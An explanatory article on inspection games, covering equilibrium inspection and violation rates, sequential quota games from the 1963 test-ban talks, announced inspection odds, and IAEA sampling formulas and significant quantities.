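# Inspection games: random inspection against an inspectee who tries to evade it

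## The inspection problem and its simplest game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector and an inspectee over a rule. The inspector checks whether the inspectee keeps the rule, but has too few people, instruments or hours to check everything. The inspectee may gain by breaking the rule, and tries to hide any violation. The models belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to the arms-control and disarmament studies of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. Customs checks and ticket inspection on trains have the same structure.

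The inspector's first aim is to deter violations. Catching a violator is useful, but the inspector would prefer that no violation had occurred. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, take their wording of this aim, deterrence "by the risk of early detection", from the international rules for nuclear inspection. The inspectee weighs the gain from a violation against the chance and consequences of discovery, and will comply if the risk is too high.

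Nuclear inspection also shows why inspectors cannot check everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025, with nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras covering some of the time in between. The agency expects its workload to keep growing.

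Avenhaus and Krieger reserve the term inspection game for cases where the inspector wants to prevent illegal behaviour. This excludes two similar problems. In quality control, an inspector also samples a few items out of many, but nobody places the defects to evade inspection. In a search problem, an opponent does hide, such as a submarine escaping a destroyer in wartime, but hiding breaks no rule and the searcher is not trying to deter it. Similar mathematics sometimes applies outside this definition, as when an engineer cautiously assumes that a machine will fail at the worst possible moment and ends up with a model very like an inspection game.

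### Two players with two choices each

On a single occasion, the inspector decides whether to inspect and the inspectee decides whether to comply or violate, each without seeing the other's choice. We assume for now that an inspection always detects a violation and never raises a false alarm. The table below uses the arms-control payoffs from Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, and adds a cost *e* for each inspection. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

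| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −e, 0 | −a − e, −b |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 | −c, g |

Compared with complying, the inspectee gains *g* from an undetected violation and incurs a penalty *b* for a detected one. The inspector loses *c* if a violation goes undetected and a smaller amount, *a*, if it is detected. Inspecting must be worthwhile when the inspectee violates, so *a* + *e* < *c*.

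If the inspector always inspects, the inspectee does best to comply, since 0 is better than −b. But if the inspectee always complies, the inspector does better not to inspect, which saves e. If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee can gain g without risk, and so violates. If the inspectee always violates, the inspector prefers to inspect, losing a + e instead of c. In each of the four cells, then, one party would do better by changing its choice.

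A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one in mixed strategies, where each party chooses at random with set probabilities. A party randomizes only when both options are worth the same to it, because otherwise it would take the better one. Each side's equilibrium probability is therefore the one that makes the *other* side indifferent.

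Let the inspector inspect with probability p. A violation then costs the inspectee b with probability p and brings it g with probability 1 − p, while compliance brings 0. The two are equal when

−bp + g(1 − p) = 0, so that p = g/(g + b).

Now let the inspectee violate with probability q. Inspecting costs the inspector e, plus a further a with probability q. Staying at home costs c with probability q. These are equal when

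e + aq = cq, so that q = e/(c − a).

Each side's equilibrium probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. A heavier penalty therefore lowers the rate of inspection but does not change the rate of violation. This result is much disputed.

Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, give a numerical version of the game. A violator gains 2 if not inspected and loses 1 if inspected. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting a complier, loses 2 if a violation goes undetected, and gains 1 by catching a violator. Each side is indifferent between its two options when the inspector inspects with probability 2/3 and the inspectee violates with probability 1/4. The inspectee's average payoff is then 0, the same as from complying. The inspector's is −1/2, compared with 0 if the inspectee complied and the inspector did not inspect.

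### The deterrence threshold

Inspections matter to the inspectee only so far as they lead to discovery. Write P for the detection probability, the chance that a violation comes to light, taking all inspections together. In the simple table P is the same thing as p, because every inspection succeeds. A violation is worth (1 − P)g − Pb to the inspectee, and this falls to zero at the deterrence threshold:

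P = g/(g + b).

Above the threshold, the inspectee does better by complying. The threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to gain. If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector needs a detection probability of 0.5. The required probability falls to 0.25 if the penalty is three times the gain, and to 0.1 if it is nine times the gain. It rises to 0.75 if the penalty is a third of the gain, and to 1 if there is no penalty.

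The quantities g and b are easy to find for a bus fare but hard to estimate for a state considering a secret weapons programme. Avenhaus and Krieger call them political parameters, to distinguish them from technical ones such as the reliability of an instrument. An inspector who cannot estimate them can still use the formula to work out which inspectees a detection probability P would deter, namely those whose gain is less than P/(1 − P) times their penalty. At P = 0.5, the penalty must be greater than the gain; at P = 0.2, it must be more than four times the gain.

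In equilibrium, the inspector inspects at exactly this threshold rate, and the inspectee still violates with probability q. Inspecting slightly more often would bring full compliance, but the inspector would then be tempted to stop inspecting to save the cost, unless bound by a commitment announced in advance.

According to Avenhaus, arms-control officials and political scientists often complain that the analysts assume a state may cheat even though it has ratified the treaty. The reply is that one can show compliance is an equilibrium only by working out what the state would get by violating the treaty.

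### Why a caught violation is still a bad result

The table gives the inspector −a for a caught violation, which is worse than the 0 it gets from compliance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains that a violation means the inspection regime has failed, so both parties usually prefer compliance to a caught violation. It credits this assumption to the game theorist Michael Maschler. The assumption makes the game non-zero-sum, because both sides can lose at once, whereas in a zero-sum game whatever one side wins, the other loses. A zero-sum version of the table would give the inspector +b for a caught violation, so an inspector that could catch violations would hope for them, which is a strange thing to assume of a treaty authority.

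Zero-sum models are still useful when the analyst assumes that the inspectee will violate and asks only how soon the inspector will find out. The two players' interests are then directly opposed, and the analyst can leave out the political parameters. Those parameters matter again when the analyst asks about deterrence or allows for false alarms, which harm both the inspectee and the inspector.

The inspector's cost from a detected violation, a, does not affect how often the inspector must inspect, but it does affect how often the inspectee violates. Suppose an undetected violation costs the inspector 10 and an inspection costs 1. If a detected violation costs 2, the equilibrium violation probability is 1/8. If embarrassment or disruption raises that cost to 6, the probability doubles to 1/4. The higher cost gives the inspector less reason to inspect, so the inspectee can violate more often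 before inspection becomes worthwhile.

### Ticket control in Munich

Unlike a treaty authority, a transport company may earn more from a caught fare dodger, who pays a fine, than from an honest passenger. Avenhaus uses the example of Munich's public transport to show how the simple game can help a company decide how often to check. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported the city treasurer's complaint that ticket inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost. A single inspector would collect plenty of fines because many passengers would ride free, but if every passenger were checked, everyone would pay and an expensive staff would collect no fines.

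An honest passenger pays the fare whether or not an inspector comes. A dodger pays the fine if an inspector comes and otherwise pays nothing. The passenger is indifferent when the control probability times the fine equals the fare, so

control probability = fare / fine.

This is the deterrence threshold again. The gain from dodging is the fare saved. The penalty, relative to compliance, is the fine minus the fare, because a dodger who is caught pays the fine but not the fare. The gain and the penalty therefore add up to the fine.

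The company is indifferent between checking and not checking when the fines from an average check equal its cost. This happens when the share of dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so some passengers still dodge in equilibrium. Suppose the fare is 2 euros, the fine is 40 euros and a check costs 1 euro. The company should then check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% will ride without a ticket. A habitual dodger would pay 2 euros a trip on average, the same as a passenger who buys a ticket.

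According to Avenhaus, the real control rate in Munich was roughly what the formula recommends. So why did the inspectors lose money? He offers two reasons, admitting that they are speculation. The checks were not purely random, since regular dodgers often recognized the inspectors before these could do their job. And passengers differ a great deal in how often they travel, at what hours and for how long, which the inspectors did not take into account well enough. (Passengers who have a monthly pass and forget it at home, he adds, make no significant difference.)

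The treasurer's figure is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Fines covered half the cost, so the inspectors caught about half as many dodgers as they needed to break even. Dodgers may have slipped away, or passengers may have been more honest than the model assumes, since Avenhaus deliberately leaves morals out. The company needed less recognizable inspectors in the first case, but could have managed with fewer inspectors in the second.

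### What goes into a detection probability

Munich's habitual dodgers also expose a weakness in the simple table, which treats inspection and detection as the same event. In practice, an inspection detects a violation only if the visit happens while there is something to find, the sample includes the item or place where the violation is, and the check identifies the violation. The detection probability P is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. If they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, P is 0.27, although none of the three looks very low by itself. That is enough to deter a violation only if the penalty is at least 2.7 times the gain.

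Timing can be the weakest of the three. The IAEA uses conversion times, the periods a state would need to turn different nuclear materials into metal parts for a bomb. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. One surprise visit a year, on a random day, has about a 2% chance of falling in any given seven-day period. On its own, it would deter a plutonium diversion only if the penalty were about fifty times the gain.

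*Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) separates sampling from recognition in the IAEA's calculations, calling them selection probability and identification probability. If an inspection exposes a violation only with probability λ, the result of Kolokoltsov and colleagues gives a necessary inspection rate of g/(λ(g + b)), where g is the gain from violating and b is the penalty. When the penalty is three times the gain, the inspector must inspect 25% of the time with a perfect check and 50% of the time with a check that works half the time. If λ is below 0.25, violation remains profitable even under constant inspection, and the inspector needs a better instrument or a heavier penalty.

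The inspectee can also trade one factor against another. *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) models a hypothetical storage pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies of 96 pins each. A diverter needs 384 pins to obtain 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount the calculation treats as significant. The inspectors measure 100 assemblies: 25 with an instrument that can detect a single missing pin, 65 with one that can detect a loss only when about 30% of the pins are missing, and 10 with one that can detect only an empty assembly.

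Emptying four assemblies gives the inspectors few targets, but any of the three instruments will detect one, and the detection probability is about 15%. Taking one pin from each of 384 assemblies escapes the two cruder instruments, but leaves so many targets that inspectors will almost certainly find one with the best instrument. If every affected assembly loses the same number of pins, the diverter's best plan is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which is just too few per assembly for the second instrument to detect. The detection probability is then about 13%, and the penalty would have to be 6.6 times the gain to deter the diverter. On the same figures, taking one more pin from each of those 14 assemblies would raise the detection probability to about 40%.

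## The 1960s: a fixed number of inspections, and announcing the odds

In April 1963 the United States and Britain were asking for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to support a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union was offering three. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always tell it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. The Soviet Union worried that they would also spy.

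The two sides had come this close partly because of a misunderstanding. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted on-site inspection in principle, believing that the United States would accept two to four visits a year. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the American ambassador remembered mentioning only eight to ten, already fewer than the earlier figure of twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered in January that he thought inspection unnecessary and would allow two or three visits a year only for the sake of an agreement. According to the Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks, negotiators then met ten times in New York and Washington before the Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January.

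In a joint letter of 15 April, which the Department of State (1963) cabled to Moscow, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, took up an idea from the neutral countries at the Geneva disarmament conference. The parties might agree on one quota for several years and use it more flexibly than an annual one. A newspaper report of that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the quota at about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year.

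The talks produced no agreement on a number, and the treaty signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials in Washington also disagreed among themselves.

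Under a quota of any size, the inspector has a few visits to make over a long period, and the inspectee can count them.

The US government paid for research on such problems through its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961. According to the agency's official history of the Johnson years, *The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, a small part of its outside research money went into advanced mathematics, including game theory. Far more went into studies of strategic weapons and how to verify limits on them. The early verification studies assumed that on-site inspectors would have to provide all the assurance a country needed, and generally called for inspections so intrusive that no government seemed likely to accept them. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns were among the mathematicians under contract, and worked on gradual disarmament between 1965 and 1968.

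The inspection game itself came slightly earlier, from the RAND Corporation. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a test ban. Test-ban inspection remained the field's main subject until about 1968. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, observe that work in these years concentrated on game theory and paid less attention to measurement errors.

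### Dresher's game

An agreement runs for n periods, and the inspector may inspect in m of them. The inspectee may violate in one period at most. In each period the two sides choose without seeing each other's choice. Afterwards the inspectee knows whether an inspector came, so it always knows how many inspections remain. An inspection detects the violation only if both happen in the same period, in which case detection is certain and the game ends.

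In Dresher's game, the inspector wins 1 for a detected violation, loses 1 for an undetected one and gets 0 for compliance, and the inspectee gets the opposite. The game is therefore zero-sum, and the penalty equals the gain. To allow for other penalties, let the gain g be 1, so that b is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. Let w(n, m) be the inspectee's value (its expected payoff) when n periods and m inspections remain and it has not yet violated.

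If no inspections are left, the inspectee violates safely, so w(n, 0) = 1. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspector can inspect in every period and the inspectee complies, so w(n, m) = 0. In all other cases, the current period is a two-by-two game like the one for a single occasion, except that compliance leads to a further game. The table lists the inspectee's payoffs.

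| | Inspectee complies this period | Inspectee violates this period |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | w(n − 1, m − 1) | −b |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | w(n − 1, m) | 1 |

The inspector again chooses the probability p that makes the inspectee indifferent:

p·w(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p)·w(n − 1, m) = (1 − p) − bp.

Either side of this equation is w(n, m). Starting from games of one period, the analyst can work up to games of any length.

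Suppose there are two periods, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain. If the inspector comes in the first period, the inspectee can safely violate in the second, so w(1, 0) = 1. If the inspector doesn't come in the first period, it will certainly come in the second, so w(1, 1) = 0. The equation becomes p = 1 − 2p, which gives p = 1/3, and the inspectee's value is also 1/3.

The inspector visits in the first period only a third of the time because the inspectee can comply in that period and watch for the visit. If the inspector chose the period by tossing a coin, the visit would come early half the time, and the inspectee could then violate in the second period without risk, for an average gain of 1/2. Visiting early less often makes watching less profitable. A coin toss would be good enough against an inspectee that could not see the visit, since a detection probability of 0.5 is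 enough to deter a violation when the penalty equals the gain.

### The solution in full

Dresher solved the case in which penalty and gain are equal. According to Ferguson and Melolidakis, Maschler and later Höpfinger, working independently, solved it for any ratio between them. The neatest version is in von Stengel, and uses the sum

s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) bᵐ⁻ⁱ, over i from 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing i things out of n. The inspectee's value and the probability of inspection in the first period are then

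w(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m),

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m).

Checking this requires two properties of the sum. The first is s(n, m) = s(n − 1, m − 1) + s(n − 1, m), the same rule that makes each number in Pascal's triangle the sum of the two above it. So the probability of not inspecting is s(n − 1, m) / s(n, m). The second is b·s(n − 1, m − 1) = s(n − 1, m) − C(n − 1, m).

When we substitute the formulas for the shorter games into the compliance column, the terms s(n − 1, m − 1) and s(n − 1, m) cancel, leaving [C(n − 2, m − 1) + C(n − 2, m)] / s(n, m), which equals C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m). The violation column gives [s(n − 1, m) − b·s(n − 1, m − 1)] / s(n, m), which is the same number by the second property, so the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, as the equilibrium requires.

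Suppose the agreement covers twelve months with three inspections. If b = 1, then s(12, 3) = 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 = 299 and C(11, 3) = 165. The inspectee's value is 165/299, or 0.55 of the gain, and the inspector inspects in the first month with probability 67/299, or 0.22. If b = 10, s(12, 3) rises to 3,080, the inspectee's value falls to 0.054 of the gain, and the first-month probability falls to 0.086. The next table adds the cases of one inspection and seven inspections.

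| Inspections in 12 months | Value, b = 1 | First-month probability, b = 1 | Value, b = 10 | First-month probability, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.077 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.054 | 0.086 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.00001 | 0.091 |

The first-month probability is always below the deterrence threshold, which is 0.5 for b = 1 and 0.091 for b = 10. The reason is that the inspectee can wait. Waiting is worth w, so the inspector does not have to make an immediate violation worthless, only no better than waiting. Setting (1 − p) − bp equal to w gives

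p = (1 − w) / (1 + b),

the threshold multiplied by 1 − w. With few inspections, waiting is worth a lot, and the inspector holds its visits back. A single inspection is the extreme case: the inspector assigns equal probability to every period but the last, and 1 + b times as much to the last. For twelve months and b = 10, that is 1/22 for each of the first eleven months and 1/2 for the twelfth.

In an example from Ferguson and Melolidakis, a firm has twenty truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one a day in the river for twenty days. Legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught, and a firm that has been caught can go on dumping. The inspector has only one inspection and should use it on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with twenty periods, one inspection and b = 1, the probability would be 1/21. The difference arises because a state planning one secret test loses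 nothing by waiting for a better month, whereas the firm has a load for every day and loses a saving whenever it doesn't dump, so the full threshold applies from the start.

The inspectee benefits from being able to count the visits. If it could not see them, the inspector could pick three of the twelve months at random, and a violation in any month would have a 1/4 chance of coinciding with an inspection. This would deter any inspectee facing a penalty of more than three times the gain. With visible visits, an inspectee facing a penalty of ten times the gain still has an expected payoff of 0.054. Avenhaus and Krieger prove that whenever there are fewer inspections than periods, the inspectee's payoff is higher with visible inspections than in the hidden game in which it violates.

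### Three or seven?

Over a calendar of twelve months, increasing the number of inspections from three to seven would have cut the value of a violation from 0.55 to 0.10 if the penalty equalled the gain. If the penalty were ten times the gain, the value would already have been only 0.054 with three inspections. How much the four extra inspections mattered therefore depended on what each government thought would happen to a country caught testing, which seismologists could not tell them.

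The inspectors would have gone to particular seismic events, so events are a better unit than months. Suppose that there were 100 events in a year that the instruments could not identify, and that the penalty was ten times the gain. Three inspections would still leave the inspectee a value of 0.71, and seven would leave 0.36. If better instruments cut the number of unidentified events to 12, three inspections would bring the value down to 0.054.

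This makes sense of a complaint in Kennedy's letter. Khrushchev had offered sites for three unmanned seismic stations, all outside the most earthquake-prone areas. Kennedy thought the stations would help detect events but doubted they would identify many as earthquakes. He wanted stations that would, in Dresher's terms, reduce n.

The proposed quota over several years also performs better in the model than its average of four inspections a year would suggest. If three inspections a year for seven years are pooled into one allowance of 21 over 84 months, and the penalty is ten times the gain, the value of a single violation is below 0.0001. With separate annual quotas it is at least 0.054, since the inspectee could comply for six years and play the game only in the seventh. The threshold in this case is about one inspection every eleven months, and the quota allows one every four. In a single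 year, a few inspections may by chance come early and exhaust the quota, but over seven years such bunching evens out.

Pooling has much less effect when the penalty only equals the gain. The threshold is then one inspection every two months, so three a year are too few however the parties divide them. The pooled value is 0.51.

### Violations that nobody saw

The recursion implicitly assumes that the inspector knows whether the inspectee violated in a period without inspection, since that determines which smaller game comes next. In practice, the inspector does not know this.

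The difficulty disappears when the inspectee can violate only once. If it has already violated undetected, nothing the inspector does later will change the outcome, so the inspector can act as if the violation were still to come.

An inspectee that steals nuclear material in instalments may plan several violations, and the last may be worth much more than the first because it completes a bomb. Von Stengel's game allows any number of violations, at most one per period, with a different gain for each. The inspectee keeps what it has gained until an inspection catches it, which ends the game. The game's value to the inspectee now depends on how many violations it plans and what each is worth. With twelve months, three inspections and b = 1, the value is 285/299 for two equally valuable violations, up from 165/299 for one. But the probability of inspection is still s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),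 which depends only on the remaining periods, the remaining inspections and b, all of which the inspector knows.

Dresher had solved two versions of his game, one with a single violation and one in which the inspectee violates as often as it can. He worked out their values but not the inspection probabilities, which are the same in both versions. Von Stengel suspects that Dresher would have noticed this if he had calculated them.

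The result requires the penalty for each violation to be the same multiple of the gain from that violation. Suppose that two periods and one inspection remain. The inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/(2 + penalty/gain), using the penalty and gain for the *next* violation. If the first theft gains 1, the second gains 4, and the penalty for either is 1, this probability is 1/3 before the first theft and 0.44 after it. An inspector who did not inspect in the earlier period cannot tell which applies. If the penalty for the second theft were 4, the probability would be 1/3 in both cases.

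Von Stengel proves that no other penalty rule works in this type of game. A fine proportional to the amount stolen meets the condition. International sanctions that are the same for the first kilogram as for the last do not, and under them the inspector's best strategy depends on events it has not observed.

### Maschler's step: announcing the odds

So far both sides have chosen in secret, and the inspectee violates some of the time. In the game with two periods and one inspection, suppose the inspector loses half as much from a detected violation as from an undetected one. Avenhaus and Krieger's formula then gives a probability of 2/3 that the inspectee violates in the first period, whatever the penalty.

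Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce its probabilities in advance. The inspectee cannot reasonably do the same, because it has promised to comply and would be announcing how likely it is to break that promise. In Maschler's version the inspector therefore moves first. It announces its inspection probability and is bound to keep to it, and the inspectee then responds.

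The table for a single occasion is enough to show what happens. As before, the inspector loses e if it inspects, an additional a if it detects a violation, and c if it misses one. Suppose it commits to inspecting with probability p.

If p is below the threshold g/(g + b), the inspectee violates. The inspector's payoff is then −p(a + e) − (1 − p)c, which improves as p rises because the inspector catches more violations. If p is above the threshold, the inspectee complies. The inspector's payoff is then −pe, which gets worse as p rises because the extra inspections cost money without preventing any more violations. The inspector's best commitment is therefore at the threshold, provided that the inspectee complies there.

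At the threshold, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that it would then choose what suits the inspector. The later argument in von Stengel does not rely on this assumption. If the inspectee violated at the threshold, the inspector could raise p slightly and obtain full compliance with almost no loss in payoff. But a smaller increase would always be better, so the inspector would have no best choice and the game would have no equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the inspector commits to the threshold and the inspectee complies.

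Suppose the penalty equals the gain in the earlier example, where e = 1, a = 2 and c = 10, and the inspectee violates an eighth of the time. Without an announcement, the inspector inspects half the time and loses 1.25 on average. With a binding announcement, it still inspects half the time, but the inspectee never violates and the inspector loses only 0.5. Committing to the announced odds therefore reduces the inspector's average loss by 0.75, while the inspectee gets 0 either way.

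The same reasoning applies to Dresher's game, one period at a time. Inspections in that game don't themselves reduce the inspector's payoff, but each one uses up part of the quota, so the inspector still prefers not to inspect a complying inspectee. The argument also requires the inspector to prefer compliance at the announced probability. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and a from a detected one. If the inspectee complies, the inspector's expected loss is w = (1 − p) − bp. If the inspectee violates now, the expected loss is at least (1 − p) + ap, which is larger. So the inspector announces the same probabilities as before, and the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain.

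Announcing the odds reduces the inspector's expected loss, especially when the penalty is large. With twelve months, three inspections, and a detected violation half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, von Stengel's formulas give an expected loss of 0.87 without the announcement, whatever the penalty. With it, the loss is 0.55 if the penalty equals the inspectee's gain from violating, and 0.054 if the penalty is ten times that gain. Later authors extended the idea of commitment to tests that can err and to inspectors who must choose among many sites.

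### When the quota runs out

The inspector still loses something after announcing its odds, because the inspectee complies only while inspections remain. Once the inspector has made its last permitted visit, the probability of detection is zero for the rest of the term. The expected penalty is then zero, however large the penalty itself, so the inspectee violates.

Every violation in Maschler's version happens in this way, so w(n, m) is also the probability that the quota runs out before the term does. With three inspections in twelve months, this probability is 55% if the penalty equals the gain, and 5.4% if the penalty is ten times the gain. Every inspection would find compliance, and the inspectors could learn nothing from this perfect record about the months after their last visit.

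An agreement can avoid this by fixing a probability of inspection for each period instead of a total number. If the inspector visits each month with probability 1/11, independently of past visits, and the penalty is ten times the gain from a violation, then a violation has an expected value of zero in every month. Counting past visits doesn't help the inspectee, because three inspections by March do not make one in April any less likely. If the probability is slightly above 1/11, compliance is strictly better in every month.

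On average this takes 1.1 inspections a year, fewer than the quota of three. But the number is not capped, which is a problem for the host. In about 2% of years it would receive four or more visits, and in principle it could receive twelve. A government that regards every visit as a chance to spy may insist on a maximum, as the Soviet Union did in 1963. Adding a maximum of three to the monthly probability of 1/11 would bring the old problem back, because in 7% of years the inspector would have used its last visit before December. Von Stengel's schedule, which holds inspections back slightly, reduces this to 5.4%.

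Inspecting with a fixed probability also takes many visits if penalties are light. When the penalty equals the gain from a violation, it requires six visits a year on average.

New START, a modern treaty that capped the deployed strategic nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia, also had a yearly quota of on-site inspections. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* mentions that the treaty expired in February 2026. Dresher's result applies only partly to such a quota, because in his game a violation can be detected only in the period in which it happens. If a country mounted extra warheads after the year's last inspection and left them in place, they would still be there when the next year's quota began. Once the quota is used up, an inspectee can safely commit only violations that it can finish and clear away before the inspectors can return.

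### Why keep inspecting if nobody violates?

Maschler's solution works only if something binds the inspector to the announcement, as von Stengel accepts. Otherwise, if the announcement deters the inspectee, the inspector is again tempted to skip inspections to save their cost. An inspectee that expects this will not believe the announcement, and both sides are back in the game without commitment, where Avenhaus and Krieger find that the inspector has no strategy that deters the inspectee.

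One way to bind the inspectorate is to write the frequency of inspection into the treaty. Skipping an inspection, even to save money in a quiet month, is then a breach of the rules. The decision passes to the people who draft the treaty. In the example above, an inspector deciding on a single month would save the cost of a visit by staying at home. The drafters instead compare an average loss of 0.5 under the announced policy with 1.25 without it, so they have good reason to bind the inspector.

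But a rule to inspect with probability 1/11 is hard to enforce if the inspector draws the lots in private. An honest inspector would stay away for a whole year 32% of the time, so the inspectee could not tell after such a year whether the inspector had stopped inspecting. It might take several years of records to find out. An inspector could also cheat by coming more often than agreed and blaming chance.

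Von Stengel therefore suggests combining the frequency with a public randomizing device. Maschler originally imagined a roulette wheel whose odds both sides can check. Everyone can then see whether the inspector goes when the wheel lands on an inspection, and the inspector has no excuse for going otherwise. A single missed visit is enough to show that the inspector has stopped keeping its word.

An inspectee that saw the result of the draw before choosing would comply when the wheel selected an inspection and violate when it did not. In the model, the wheel turns at the same moment as the inspectee chooses. A real agreement would have to keep each result secret until the inspectee could no longer change its plans for that period, then publish it so that the inspectee could check that the inspector had obeyed it.

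## Nuclear safeguards from the 1970s: how many items to check, and which

After the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspection theorists turned from test bans to nuclear material. States that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons agreed to let the IAEA verify the nuclear material they held. The agency relies heavily on accountancy. The operator of a plant keeps a record of its material, and inspectors compare the record with what they find. Avenhaus and colleagues note that this brought statistical decision theory into the models.

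Inspectors start from an itemized list that gives the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec (2026), who describes this list in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests a similar one for chips and other hardware in data centers. A fuel plant's list can run to tens of thousands of containers, and inspectors have time to measure only a small fraction of them. An inspectee that wants material for a weapon can empty some containers and leave the records unchanged. The inspectors therefore have to decide how many containers to measure, and which ones.

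### The chance of missing every falsified item

Suppose the list has N items, of which D are falsified. The inspector measures n items, drawn at random without replacement, and a measurement always recognizes a falsified item. The inspection fails only if all n come from the N − D honest items. The probability of this is

C(N − D, n) / C(N, n).

The same number is easier to handle if we follow the falsified items instead of the inspector. The chance that the first of them lies outside the sample is (N − n)/N. Given that it does, the chance for the next is (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for D factors. Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before, so the probability of missing all of them is at most

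(1 − n/N)ᴰ.

If we set this equal to β, the non-detection probability that the inspector will accept, and solve for n, we get the IAEA's working formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

The formula slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so it gives a sample slightly larger than necessary. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* finds that the excess is at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

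If 50 items on a list of 1,000 are falsified and the inspector wants a 90% chance of finding at least one, then β is 0.1 and the formula gives 45.007, or about 45 items. The agency always rounds up, so it would check 46, although by the exact calculation 44 are enough. For a list of 100,000 items with the same 5% falsified, the formula gives 46.04, so a list a hundred times as long needs about one more check.

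This happens because each draw has about a 5% chance of hitting a falsified item, whatever the length of the list. For long lists the formula reduces to ln(1/β) divided by the falsified share, which here is 2.3/0.05, or 46. The length matters only when the sample is a large part of the list. With 5 falsified items among 100, for example, 37 checks are enough.

But the inspectee decides how many items to falsify and has no reason to falsify 5% of them. If it needs to falsify only 50 of the 100,000, the inspector must check about 4,500 items.

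### Choosing how much to steal

The next table shows what the inspectee can gain in safety by falsifying fewer items on a list of 1,000.

| Falsified items | Chance that 45 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 900 |
| 5 | 21% | 369 |
| 10 | 37% | 206 |
| 20 | 60% | 109 |
| 50 | 90% | 45 |
| 100 | 99% | 23 |

A smaller theft is harder to find, but it also yields less. Suppose each falsified item is worth v to the inspectee, and the penalty b is the same however many it has falsified. If the inspector checks a fraction f of the list, falsifying D items is worth

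(1 − f)ᴰ(vD + b) − b.

With 45 checks on 1,000 items and a penalty of 10v, the inspectee does best to falsify 12 items. The detection probability is then 42%, and the expected payoff is 2.7v. To deter the inspectee altogether, the penalty must be more than about 21 times the value of one item. At about 21 times, the deterrence threshold v/(v + b) falls to 4.5%, which is the probability of detecting a single falsified item. The expected payoff from falsifying one item is then zero, and each further item lowers it.

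An inspector would have to measure almost every item to have a high probability of catching the theft of a single one. To measure fewer, the inspector needs to know which thefts are too small to matter. Goods that a thief can sell one at a time may have no natural threshold, but nuclear material has a rough one, because a bomb requires a minimum amount of it.

### Significant quantities and detection goals

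The model agreement for safeguards under the treaty left its key terms undefined. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts how the agency asked a group of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to define them. In 1977, after several years of work, the group submitted numbers for the amount of material, the time allowed for detection, the detection probability and the false alarm probability.

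The amount is the significant quantity. In its safeguards glossary the IAEA defines this as the approximate amount of material for which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing, so it is not the same as a critical mass. The current values are:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
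| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

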